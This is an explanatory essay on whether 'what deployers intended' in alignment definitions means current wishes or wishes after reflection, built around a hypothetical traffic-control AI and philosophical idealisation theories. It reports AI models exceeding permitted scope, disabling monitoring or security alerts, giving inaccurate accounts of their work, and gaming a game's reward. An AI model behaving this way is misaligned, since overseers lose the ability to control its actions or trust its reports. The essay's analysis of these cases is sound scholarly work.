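# What "the deployers intended" means in defining AI alignment: current wishes or wishes after reflection

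## The survey question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most definitions say that an aligned system does, or tries to do, what the people in charge of it intended. Such a definition leaves open whether this means what those people want now or what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think. The two often differ, and an AI system that serves the first can defeat the second.

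The ambiguity came up in a survey that Rob Bensinger ran in May 2021. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. He published the replies as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). His second question asked how likely it is that the future as a whole will turn out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

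One MIRI researcher answered 70% to this question and 80% to its companion, which asked about the same loss arising from too little technical safety research. The researcher commented that a lot depends on how one interprets the words about what the deployers wanted or intended, and asked, "does it refer to current values or values after some reflection process?" Bensinger had attached three notes to his questions, explaining what he meant by technical safety research, which imaginary world to use as the comparison for the first question, and why he asked both. He did not explain "wanted/intended" in any of them. Each respondent therefore had to choose a reading, knowingly or not, and the researcher did not say which one the 70% was based on.

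### A city council and its traffic deaths

A hypothetical case shows how deployers' current wishes can differ from their wishes after reflection. A city loses thirty people a year to traffic accidents. Its council buys an AI system, gives it control of the signals, speed limits and street layout, and tells it to reduce the deaths. The system finds from the accident records that most of the dead were pedestrians crossing wide roads between junctions. It proposes fences along those roads, fewer crossings, and longer green phases for cars. The councillors read the plan, which conceals nothing, and approve every measure. In the first year deaths fall to twelve. If asked then, all the councillors would call the project a success.

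The other effects appear more slowly. People who cannot easily cross the road stop walking, and shops that depended on passers-by close. Older residents go out less because the nearest crossing is now half a kilometre away. If the first year's reduction in deaths continues, the system will have prevented about 180 deaths by year ten, but it will also have changed the city in ways few of its councillors would have chosen.

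Now suppose that on the night of the first vote somebody had given the councillors a full and accurate account of those ten years, and a few months to argue about it. Suppose also that they would then have voted no and asked for slower traffic and more crossings, a plan that prevents perhaps twelve deaths a year instead of eighteen but leaves the streets open. A reasonable councillor could refuse that trade, but the example assumes only that this council would have made it, not that it would have been right to.

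Did the system do what the council intended? At the time of the vote the council wanted exactly those fences, so in one sense it plainly did. In another sense it did not, since the council would have rejected the fences had it known what they would do to the city. The facts about the system are the same either way, down to the last signal timing, and no amount of inspecting its code would decide between the two answers. They come from two readings of "intended":

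- On the **current reading**, an AI does what its deployers intended if it does what they want at the time, with the knowledge and values they then have.
- On the **reflective reading**, an AI does what its deployers intended if it does what they would want after learning more and thinking longer.

We can call a case "obeyed but regretted" if, like the fences, it involves an AI doing what its deployers want now but they would reject the result after reflection.

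The verdicts swap if the system instead predicts the ten-year effects, declines to put up the fences, and builds new crossings over the council's objections. This system succeeds on the reflective reading but fails rather badly on the current one, because it has overruled an elected council about the council's own streets. Many people would find this second system more alarming than the first, so the reflective reading cannot simply be the current reading with the mistakes removed.

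Reflection in this sense is hypothetical, and the deployers may never actually do it. It means what the council that sat on the first night would have concluded if it had had the information it lacked. The council that sits in year ten is a different body, because elections have changed its membership and the remaining members have spent a decade behind the fences and may have grown used to them. If the later council regrets the vote, that is good but not conclusive evidence of what the earlier one would have wanted with fuller knowledge. Contentment in year ten would be weaker evidence.

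Reflection also involves both learning facts and weighing considerations against each other. The councillors would learn facts such as how many shops close. They would also have to weigh, say, a walkable city against six lives a year, and they could know every fact and still be unsure. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how such reflection should go, which differ in how much of each activity they involve.

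### Deployers, developers, operators and users

Bensinger asked about "the people deploying" AI systems. In the city those people are the councillors, but other people are involved with the system too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, separates the roles using definitions from American and Australian government standards. Developers create general-purpose models, or specialised systems for a particular industry. Deployers put an AI system into products or services, for use inside their own organisation or for customers and the public. Users are people who use or rely on the system without changing it much, and affected stakeholders feel its effects indirectly.

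In Bensinger's question, the deployers are the people or organisation who put an AI system to work and whose wishes it has to serve. The traffic system could involve five separate groups. One company trained the underlying model, another made the traffic product, the council deployed it, engineers in the control room use it daily, and pedestrians and shopkeepers live with the result. "Operator", a common word in writing on alignment, usually means the person the AI works for, who may be the deployer or an employee who instructs the system on the deployer's behalf. A single organisation can also fill several roles, as when an AI company runs its own model on its own research and so is developer, deployer and user at once.

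It matters who the deployers are, because the parties can want different things. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes up a scheme from Gabriel and Keeling (2025), who treat alignment as an arrangement among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. The paper focuses on the developer. The developer chose every feature of the system that a user meets and may revise any of them, so an AI can serve a user's interests at a given moment while the developer's choices do not. For instance, the company behind the traffic product might have tuned it to produce quick, visible drops in deaths because the company's contracts come up for renewal every two years. The fences would then reflect the company's wishes as much as the council's.

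That dispute is about whose intentions count, and settling it leaves open which of their intentions count. Even if everyone agrees that the council's intentions are the ones that matter, these could be the wishes it holds tonight or those it would hold after reflection. Recent official definitions address the first question more fully than the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment in its glossary as an AI's tendency to apply its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. The entry adds that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. It does not specify whether it means their current intentions or those they would have after reflection. The glossary also defines "malfunction" as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, without making this distinction.

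### Trying and doing

"Alignment" has a narrower and a broader use, and Bensinger's wording fits the broader one. The best-known narrow definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property by the more specific name "intent alignment".

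Christiano's definition concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect. The assistant may buy H apples in the belief that H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. Christiano still counts this assistant as aligned, because the assistant is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Better information would make the assistant more helpful but, on his definition, no more aligned. In the philosophical terms he uses, the assistant's aim matches H's wishes *de dicto* (as described) but not *de re* (in the thing actually done).

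Bensinger asked about AI systems "not doing/optimizing" what deployers wanted, where to optimise is to push the world steadily towards some goal. This wording covers what systems do as well as what they aim at, so an AI that tries to do what its deployers want but makes a mistake also counts as failing. Suppose the traffic system is trying to carry out the council's wishes, but two junctions are swapped in the accident database. The system retimes the wrong signals and six more people die. Under Christiano's definition, this is an aligned system that made a mistake, but under the survey's wording, it did not do what its deployers wanted. If the mistake were large enough to damage the whole future, it would belong in the answer to the second question.

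Both wordings have merits. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply ideas like "intention" or "motive" to an AI system. One cannot simply infer the motive from the objective that training rewarded. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but he notes that it would be wrong to describe a human as having an incentive to maximise it. Judging a system only by what it does avoids this difficulty, but it groups systems that make honest errors with systems that pursue goals of their own, and the two probably call for different remedies.

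The ambiguity over time remains whether alignment is defined by what an AI tries to do or by what it does. An AI that tries to do what the council wants must still determine whether that means the fences the council approves tonight or the streets it would choose after reflection. Christiano describes "what H wants" as even more problematic than "trying", and he counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. Yet he also describes that problem as getting an AI to try to do the right thing, as distinct from working out which thing is right. These descriptions fit together if the AI does some of the working out itself, as he expects an aligned AI to do, for example by judging when to ask H about apples and oranges. The two readings differ on how far the system should go beyond H's present answers.

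### The value of the future

The remaining term, the value of the future, means how good everything that happens from now on would be, taken together. Bensinger compared it with what the future *could have been*, a more demanding standard than the present. A future in which people live longer and more happily than today may still be worth drastically less than one that was within reach, though he put no figure on "drastically".

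Nobody can call one future worth less than another without some set of values to judge them by: a yardstick. Bensinger did not specify one, so the difference between present and considered wishes enters his question twice, first in the cause (what did the deployers intend?) and again in the outcome (worth less by whose lights?). The two choices are independent of each other. The fences give a different result for each combination, if the council's own values serve as the yardstick and the slower plan with more crossings was the alternative:

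| | Judged by the council's values today | Judged by the council's values after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **"Intended" means what the council wants today** | No failure and no loss | A loss, but no failure by the AI |
| **"Intended" means what the council would want after reflection** | A failure by the AI, but no loss | A failure by the AI that causes a loss |

Only the bottom right-hand cell would count toward an answer to Bensinger's second question, because he asked about losses caused by AI systems not doing what deployers intended. The choice of reading determines which futures count as alignment failures, and the choice of yardstick determines how good those futures are judged to be. Two researchers could therefore agree on every prediction about what AI systems will do and how people will respond, and still give different probabilities because they chose different readings or yardsticks.

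The damage to the city is limited because the council can take down the fences in year ten and reopen the crossings. Bensinger's survey was about existential risk, meaning permanent losses on the scale of humanity's whole future. This makes the top right-hand cell important, because there the deployers get what they asked for, the result is far worse than what they would have chosen on reflection, and it is too late to change course. On the current reading, this is a human error that the AI carried out as instructed, and the remedy is better advice to deployers and slower decisions, whereas on the reflective reading it is an alignment failure, and preventing it is part of the AI designers' job.

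## What deployers want now

Deployers' current wishes can be hard to identify, even though anybody can ask about them, because what deployers say, what they mean and what they have chosen in the past may point to different wishes. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things with which designers might align an AI: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The first three concern what a person wants at present, so they belong to the current reading. Informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and well informed, belong to the reflective reading. Interests and values need not depend on the person's wishes. An AI aligned with someone's interests does what is objectively best for them, and an AI aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

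### One instruction, four standards

Suppose the council gives its traffic system a further instruction: get the cars on Mill Road, which now average 45 km/h, down to 30.

A system that follows instructions literally could stop cars from exceeding 30 by holding the signals at red until the road jams, which would infuriate the council. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, when researchers trained an AI to maximise its score in the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*, it drove its boat in endless circles, which scored well, and never finished the race. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants AI systems to be this literal.

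The intention behind the instruction is for drivers to go more slowly but still reach their destinations. A system that understood this might narrow the lanes and time the signals so that a car travelling at a steady 30 meets green lights. It would need to know things the instruction doesn't state, such as what a road is for. Gabriel thinks that working out the intention behind an instruction may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the customs and institutions that give words their implied meaning.

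Revealed preferences are the ones that people's choices show. Suppose the council has rejected four plans to slow Mill Road in the past ten years. A system that went by this record might conclude that the council prefers fast traffic, and so put up a few signs and leave the speed unchanged. That could be right, if the council gave the instruction for show before an election. But the votes are also consistent with a council that cares about speeding and thought those four plans ugly or too expensive. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour call this problem degeneracy. Any observed behaviour would perfectly serve many possible goals, and choosing among them requires an assumption about how rational the people are. Past choices are also a poor guide to emergencies, which people seldom face. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed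 that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. This is one reason why contentment behind the fences in year ten would prove so little.

Gabriel's list has no separate entry for unstated expectations. He treats them as part of understanding an intention, so that an AI doing a mundane task would know not to destroy property or human life. Separating them is useful because an AI can carry out both an instruction and the intention behind it and still violate an unstated expectation. Say the system finds a password for the police number-plate cameras in a shared folder, identifies speeding drivers, and sends them warning letters. Traffic slows to 30 and keeps moving. The council has what it asked for and what it meant, yet the councillors would be appalled. They never specifically intended the system to stay out of police computers, because none of them had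 thought it might access them. They still seem to want this now, since it follows from what they already know and value, and any of them could confirm it in seconds.

OpenAI tests for something close to this. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI simulated using its GPT-5.6 Sol model for its own coding work and graded the model's behaviour by severity. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring systems. GPT-5.6 Sol showed Level 3 behaviour more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Because the test is based on what a reasonable user would object to, it can catch violations of widely shared expectations without anyone having to list them, but it will probably miss violations of expectations specific to one user or firm.

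A system can also violate an unstated expectation by reading an instruction too broadly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction about sending messages as applying to them.

### Trying to serve a wish, and which wish

In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for H because it is mistaken about what H wants now. It serves H's wish *de dicto*, since it is trying to do what H wants, but not *de re*, since H does not want apples. Christiano also allows an aligned assistant to be "wrong about what H wants at a particular moment in time", which suggests that he means H's current wishes. However, he later gave separate names to the preferences people state now and those they would have on reflection.

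The description "what H wants" is itself open to both readings, and the distinction between *de dicto* and *de re* does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose that H wants oranges but has an allergy to them that nobody has told H about, and would choose pears if told. Four assistants go shopping:

| What the assistant aims at | What the assistant believes | What it buys | Is this what H wants now? | Is this what H would want if told? |
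|---|---|---|---|---|
| H's present wish | H likes apples best | Apples | No | No |
| H's present wish | H likes oranges best | Oranges | Yes | No |
| What H would want if told of the allergy | The allergy is to pears | Oranges | Yes | No |
| What H would want if told of the allergy | The allergy is to oranges | Pears | No | Yes |

All four assistants are trying to do what H wants, on one reading of "wants" or the other. The two that buy oranges do so for different reasons, and one of them satisfies H's present wish only by accident. So even when we know that an assistant is sincere, we still have to find out which wish it is trying to serve and, separately, whether it will succeed.

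### Wishes that are missing, contradictory or harmful

Slowing Mill Road would send 2,000 cars a day down Station Street, past a primary school. If no councillor has thought about Station Street, then strictly speaking the council has no wish about it for the system to fulfil or defeat. The obvious solution is to consider what the councillors would say if asked. They would probably object at once to the extra traffic, and it seems fair to count that objection as something they want now, like their view of the police cameras.

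But asking a question also gives information. Councillors who are asked "Do you mind 2,000 more cars a day outside the school?" learn something they did not know, and they would learn more from further questions about accident risk and air quality. After an afternoon of this they would know more and have thought longer, so their wishes would fit the definition of the reflective reading. The boundary between current and reflective wishes is not sharp, but a rough rule is to count a wish as current if the deployers would express it straight away on hearing a plain description of what the AI is about to do, and as reflective if it takes further facts or argument. By this rule the fences in the earlier example are still a success on the current reading, since the councillors read the plan and approved it.

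An AI can often ask instead of guessing. Christiano expects an aligned AI to decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. OpenAI has given similar advice for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the company suggests that developers tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and keep working. The model should stop and ask when the scope of the task changes substantially or when the user has to make a decision, and check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. Applying this advice on Station Street still takes judgement, because a signal timing that the council can reverse in a minute could cause an irreversible accident outside the school.

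Deployers can also want things that no system could deliver together. Suppose the council wants cars on Mill Road to slow from 45 km/h to 30, but also insists that no journey become more than thirty seconds longer. If the road is 1.5 km long, driving it takes two minutes at 45 km/h and three minutes at 30. Unless drivers can save time elsewhere, they would have to average at least 36 km/h to meet the second demand, and a compromise at 33 would meet neither. A single councillor could easily hold both wishes without doing the arithmetic. On the current reading, any system would then fail to meet at least one of them, however good it is.

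Groups have a further difficulty, which can arise even if every member is consistent. Suppose three councillors rank three ways of slowing the traffic:

- Councillor A prefers humps to cameras, and cameras to new signals.
- Councillor B prefers cameras to new signals, and new signals to humps.
- Councillor C prefers new signals to humps, and humps to cameras.

Councillors A and C prefer humps to cameras, A and B prefer cameras to signals, and B and C prefer signals to humps. Whichever measure the system chooses, two of the three councillors would have preferred the same alternative. The council can reach a decision by voting on two options and then voting between the winner and the third, but here the option left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides what "the council wants".

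LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats conflicts among the people an AI serves or affects as a separate dimension, the "principals axis". He separates these conflicts from badly specified objectives and from gaps in what people know about the system, because fixing those may leave the conflict in place. A system can perform almost perfectly, and transparently, while serving one group at the expense of others. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem for institutions more than for engineers. The example of the three councillors fits this conclusion, since a rule about agendas would settle which majority the traffic system should obey, and no improvement to the system itself would.

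Some deployers have wishes that are clear, consistent and bad. A mayor might tell the system to time the traffic signals on election day so that voters from one district cannot reach the polls before they close. If the system does this, it is aligned with the mayor on the current-wishes reading. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept this consequence and worry about it. They argue that future AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks if misaligned, but that even aligned ones would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They think alignment methods that do not increase misuse are possible in principle, but that many current methods plausibly do.

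It is reasonable to use "aligned" in a way that excludes any system that helps rig an election, but this requires a standard other than the deployer's present wishes, such as Gabriel's interests or values. The mayor's wishes after reflection may not be enough, since the mayor could think for a year and still want to win. For Bensinger's second question, the current-wishes reading implies that the loss does not count, however large it is, because the AI did what its deployer wanted.

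### How AI developers define misalignment

Google DeepMind defines misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which groups the risks of advanced AI into four areas. Misalignment is when an AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". Misuse is when a user has the AI cause harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is when the AI does not know that its action will lead to harm the developer did not intend. Structural risks are harms that arise from many parties interacting, with no single one at fault.

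These definitions treat the missing and harmful wishes differently from the survey's wording. A diagram in the same paper describes misalignment as actions that the AI "knows the developer didn't intend". This is broader than acting against the developer's intent, because it includes outcomes like the traffic on Station Street, which nobody intended either to cause or to prevent. A system that knew about the diversion and went ahead would be misaligned under the diagram's wording, but arguably not under the narrower one. The definitions also leave out harm that the *developer* wants, which is neither misuse nor misalignment because both require harm against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues do say that their four areas are not exhaustive.

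The best clue to which reading they imply is in a footnote on what it means for an AI to know something. They include the case where training has taught a model to "honestly believe" that the developer's beliefs are wrong and that some harmful action is good. A system that sincerely thinks it knows better is therefore still misaligned, which points to the current-wishes reading. The footnote does not quite settle the matter, because they stipulate that the action is harmful and so do not address an AI whose view the developer would eventually share.

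The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a looser entry, which refers to conflict with human intentions, values or norms. "Intentions" most naturally means what people have in mind now, and norms are rules a society already has. "Values" could mean what people would say they value today or what they would value after reflection. The entry therefore fits current wishes better but also allows for wishes after reflection.

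OpenAI's wording leans the same way, and its tests lean further. The company describes measuring alignment as finding out how far one can trust a model "to behave as intended". It does not define "intended" there, but it lists the failures it tests for, which include bypassing explicit denials, misleading users, exceeding permissions, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety at release, says the model was more inclined than its predecessor "to go beyond the user's intent". The model sometimes took or attempted steps nobody had requested, though OpenAI says this remained rare. The alignment chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and not deceiving users. OpenAI called that model "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that it was stronger at "staying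 within its authorized scope".

Nearly all of this work compares an AI's behaviour with a restriction, permission or request that exists when the AI acts. This is probably because evaluators can check what a user authorised but have no record of what the user would have authorised after a month's thought.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar for "staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and used external tools when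 it was unsafe to do so. The model also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done.

This is a fairly clear failure on the current reading. Limits on what an AI may do are among the most explicit present wishes a user can have, and the model exceeded them. Some users might have approved the extra work after careful thought, in which case the same conduct could count as a success on the reflective reading. But the model did not ask, and a user given an inaccurate report might never learn that there was something to object to, so a user's satisfaction would be weak evidence of success on either reading.

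It is harder to say whether the model was *trying* to do what its users wanted. The published accounts describe its conduct, and a model that misjudged its permissions could behave much like one that disregarded them. Christiano's definition treats these two cases differently, but neither meets the survey's definition. The model's inaccurate reports make an honest misjudgement less likely, though a model can also be wrong about its own work. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment also requires that the model knowingly caused harm. An overstep in a test that harmed nobody would not meet that definition, even though it led OpenAI to hold back a release.

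The case also contains a milder version of the Mill Road contradiction. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where an AI stops before finishing a task. Digital Trends, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, reported Jain as saying that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Users want both, and on most tasks they can have them. The wishes conflict when the only way past an obstacle lies outside the permitted scope. In that situation, a user who has set a limit has already said that staying within it comes first.

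OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the company's claim that documents and spreadsheets made by the model follow the user's directions more closely. In its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A user who approves work based on such a report may approve something other than what the model did.

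## What deployers would want after reflection

A user who approves work on the strength of an inaccurate report has formed a wish on false information. Asking what that user would have said about an accurate report is already a small step from the current reading to the reflective one. Larger steps need more care, because "what the deployers would want after learning more and thinking longer" does not pick out a definite wish until somebody says how the learning and thinking should go. A specified way of doing this is an idealisation procedure. Each one has to settle at least five things:

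- who reflects: the whole council in debate, each councillor alone, or councillors with expert advisers
- what they learn: a short list of facts about fences, or everything relevant, including facts about themselves
- how they reason: by checking that their means serve their ends, by imagining outcomes vividly, by arguing with others, or by changing their own characters
- how long they take: an afternoon, a year or several lifetimes
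- whether they actually reflect, or an AI predicts what they would conclude.

The last of these makes a large practical difference. If the council actually adjourns for three months, a system that serves its considered wishes can wait to hear them. A system that must act tonight has to predict them, and it can get them wrong even if it knows the council's present wishes perfectly. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, pointed out in a 2019 online discussion that an AI might learn the wrong way of reflecting on a person's behalf, or start from a mistaken model of the person's mind.

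The reflective reading depends on what the deployers would want after reflection, not on what the AI concludes from its own. Suppose the traffic system considers the ethics of transport, concludes that cities should have no private cars, and closes Mill Road. The closure succeeds on the reflective reading only if the council would have come to want it too. A system could be very good at moral argument but poor at judging what this council would decide.

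### Four idealisation procedures

Philosophers developed most of the available procedures as theories of value or of what is good for a person, without AI in mind. To compare them, suppose the council leaves the decision about the fences to one deployer, its head of transport, who wants them up by Monday, mainly to prevent deaths. But last winter she attended an accident in which a child died, and since then she has found it hard to look at a wide road without thinking of it. She knows the memory affects her judgement and wishes it did so less, but she is unaware that the fences will close shops and keep older residents at home.

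In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive the fullest possible correction by facts and logic. He called this cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and nobody tells her what to value. The head of transport would picture the closed shops, the long walks to a crossing and the accident figures for every road until doing so no longer changed what she wanted. Her desire to prevent deaths would presumably survive, but her desire for the fences probably would not, because it rests partly on ignorance of their effects and partly on a single accident. However, the test removes only desires that facts and logic can change. If she had grown up disliking cyclists, and no truth about them ever weakened the dislike, it would count as rational.

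Peter Railton (1986), who acknowledges a debt to Brandt, asks a different question in *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving a person, A, full information about himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. He calls the resulting person A+, and asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual position. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even though he also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy them.

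Railton treats A+ as an adviser to A because A+ might want very different things for himself than for A. A+ already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but A may need it badly. A theory that gave A whatever A+ wants for himself would therefore never recommend that A learn anything. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, which is defining something by what would hold under a certain condition while overlooking that the condition itself would change the answer. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents the adviser as Railton's attempt to avoid it.

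The head of transport's case shows the difference. Her fully informed self would not need a survey of where pedestrians cross, because she would already know. But if that self imagined being back in the office on Monday with only the knowledge she actually has, she might want the survey before anything else, with lower speed limits on the two deadliest roads until it was done.

Railton thinks the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, rather than A+'s opinion, make the advice correct. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would give it. Railton allows that A+ may find several options equally good, and that some people may have interests in things that others find wrong or repulsive, as the mayor who wants to rig an election might.

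David Lewis (2009) separates valuing from ordinary wanting. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, he defines a value as something of the right category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing a thing to mean wanting to want it, and he counts conditions as ideal when we have imagined the thing as fully as possible. On this account the head of transport can want the fences without valuing them, since she distrusts the fear behind her wish. To meet the ideal conditions, she would have to imagine living in the fenced city and in the open one, as an old man who stays at home and as the parent of a child killed on the road. If she would then want to want open streets, they are a value for her, although the old fear might still make her want the fences. The account does not settle what she should do on Monday. Lewis also asks who "we"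 are, and that question would return as soon as the decision went back to the full council, whose members might be disposed to value different things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, designed his procedure specifically for AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his "volition", as opposed to his decision. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to the whole of humankind. It is what people would wish for under four conditions:

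- They knew more. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- They thought faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to cover thinking better. With another week to think, someone might find a much simpler way to get what they want.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, killing Steve is not part of his volition.
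- They had grown up farther together. The prediction has to include how people would influence each other, because nobody's views develop in isolation.

Four more conditions govern what the AI does with the results. It relies on the extrapolation where the results converge and where different people's wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and consistent preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and consistent preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI counts only desires that people would want it to count, and it can revise or replace the whole procedure if people would want a different one. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point for finding out what arrangement humanity wants, and he did not claim to know the answer.

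Yudkowsky also proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today. The head of transport would accept at once that she does not want to close the shops, so that part of her volition is a short distance away. It might take months of education and argument to convince her that saving six lives a year can be worth the sacrifice it requires, or that it can fail to be, so either conclusion would be at a medium distance. At a long distance, she could not even understand the conclusion. He thought that distant selves should find it much easier to veto an action than to order one, but by the time he released the essay, he doubted that such rules belonged in the initial design.

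If the four conditions were applied to the head of transport alone, she would probably no longer want the fences, because she would know their effects and the accident would influence her less. CEV proper, by contrast, would presumably leave the decision with her, because Yudkowsky holds that the people who program such an AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and humankind has no agreed wish about fences in one city. CEV is therefore an odd candidate for what "the deployers" intended, unless the deployers are all of humanity or are acting for it. Extrapolating one person's volition fits the phrase much better.

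| Procedure | What it asks about the head of transport | What happens to her wish for fences |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Which of her desires would survive all the relevant facts? | It fades, while her desire to prevent deaths remains |
| Railton | What would her fully informed self want her to seek in her actual position? | She should survey pedestrians and slow traffic first |
| Lewis | What would she want to want, having imagined it fully? | She may still want fences but values open streets |
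| Yudkowsky, applied to her alone | What would she want if she knew more, thought better and were more as she wishes to be? | It goes, along with much of the fear behind it |
| CEV of humankind | Where would everyone's extrapolated wishes agree? | Probably no verdict, so she decides |

The first four procedures all count against the fences, largely because she has so much to learn in the example. But an AI following Railton would arrange a survey on Monday, while an AI following Lewis would still need to find out how the city could get from its current state to open streets. So a developer who promises to build systems that serve deployers' considered wishes has not yet specified what those systems will do.

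### Whether an informed self can speak for the actual person

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed version of someone may be the wrong person to ask. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, illustrates the worry with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her informed self would need to feel what they feel. The actual person may lack this empathy, and so may not care what her informed self wants. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because a version of herself who loved chocolate would recommend it. Similarly, if the head of transport came to feel the isolation of every resident stuck at home, she would have changed, and the actual head of transport might fairly ask why those new wishes are hers.

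Beaulieu (1997), in a thesis on Rosati's argument, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be, so an informed self who appeals to those ideals appeals to something the actual person already cares about. This reply works well for the head of transport, who wants the accident to affect her less. It would work poorly for a deployer who is cold towards the public and content to remain so.

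Rosati also doubted that a single adviser could compare very different lives. Comparing two flavours of ice cream is easy because tasting one does not change the taster much. Someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop. Rosati argued that to appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He also points out that the argument applies only to theories in which the adviser knows *everything* about her options. He suggests that Rosati might accept a theory that asks instead what the person would want if she knew all that she is capable of knowing.

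David Sobel had reached a similar conclusion the year before in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), which argues that defining a person's good by her fully informed preferences is unworkable. Part of his reason is that the limits on our knowledge and experience help form our capacity to value things as we do, and full information removes those limits. The difficulty is clearest if a person has to live a life to know what it is like. If an adviser lived several possible lives in turn, her memories of the first would affect her experience of the second. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, it is unclear why the person who ended up with them would be a good judge of any of the lives.

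These objections do little to weaken the reflective reading in ordinary cases. The head of transport can compare two street layouts, and learn how each affects the shops, without becoming a different person. Most of what people ask AI systems to do is like this. Bensinger's question, however, concerns the value of humanity's whole future, and the possible futures could contain people and ways of living that differ from ours more than any two careers open to one person today differ from each other. If no informed self can compare those futures, then "what the deployers would want on reflection" may have no answer in the cases his survey was about.

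Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self, the adviser in Railton's account, could not reasonably want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want. What the adviser can recommend therefore depends on what it could reliably explain to me. The same applies to an AI that predicts considered wishes. If the traffic system is right that the fences are a mistake but cannot explain why, the head of transport may reasonably go on wanting them. Such a system therefore has a reason to prefer conclusions it can explain, as Yudkowsky's measure of distance also suggests.

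### Why idealise at all

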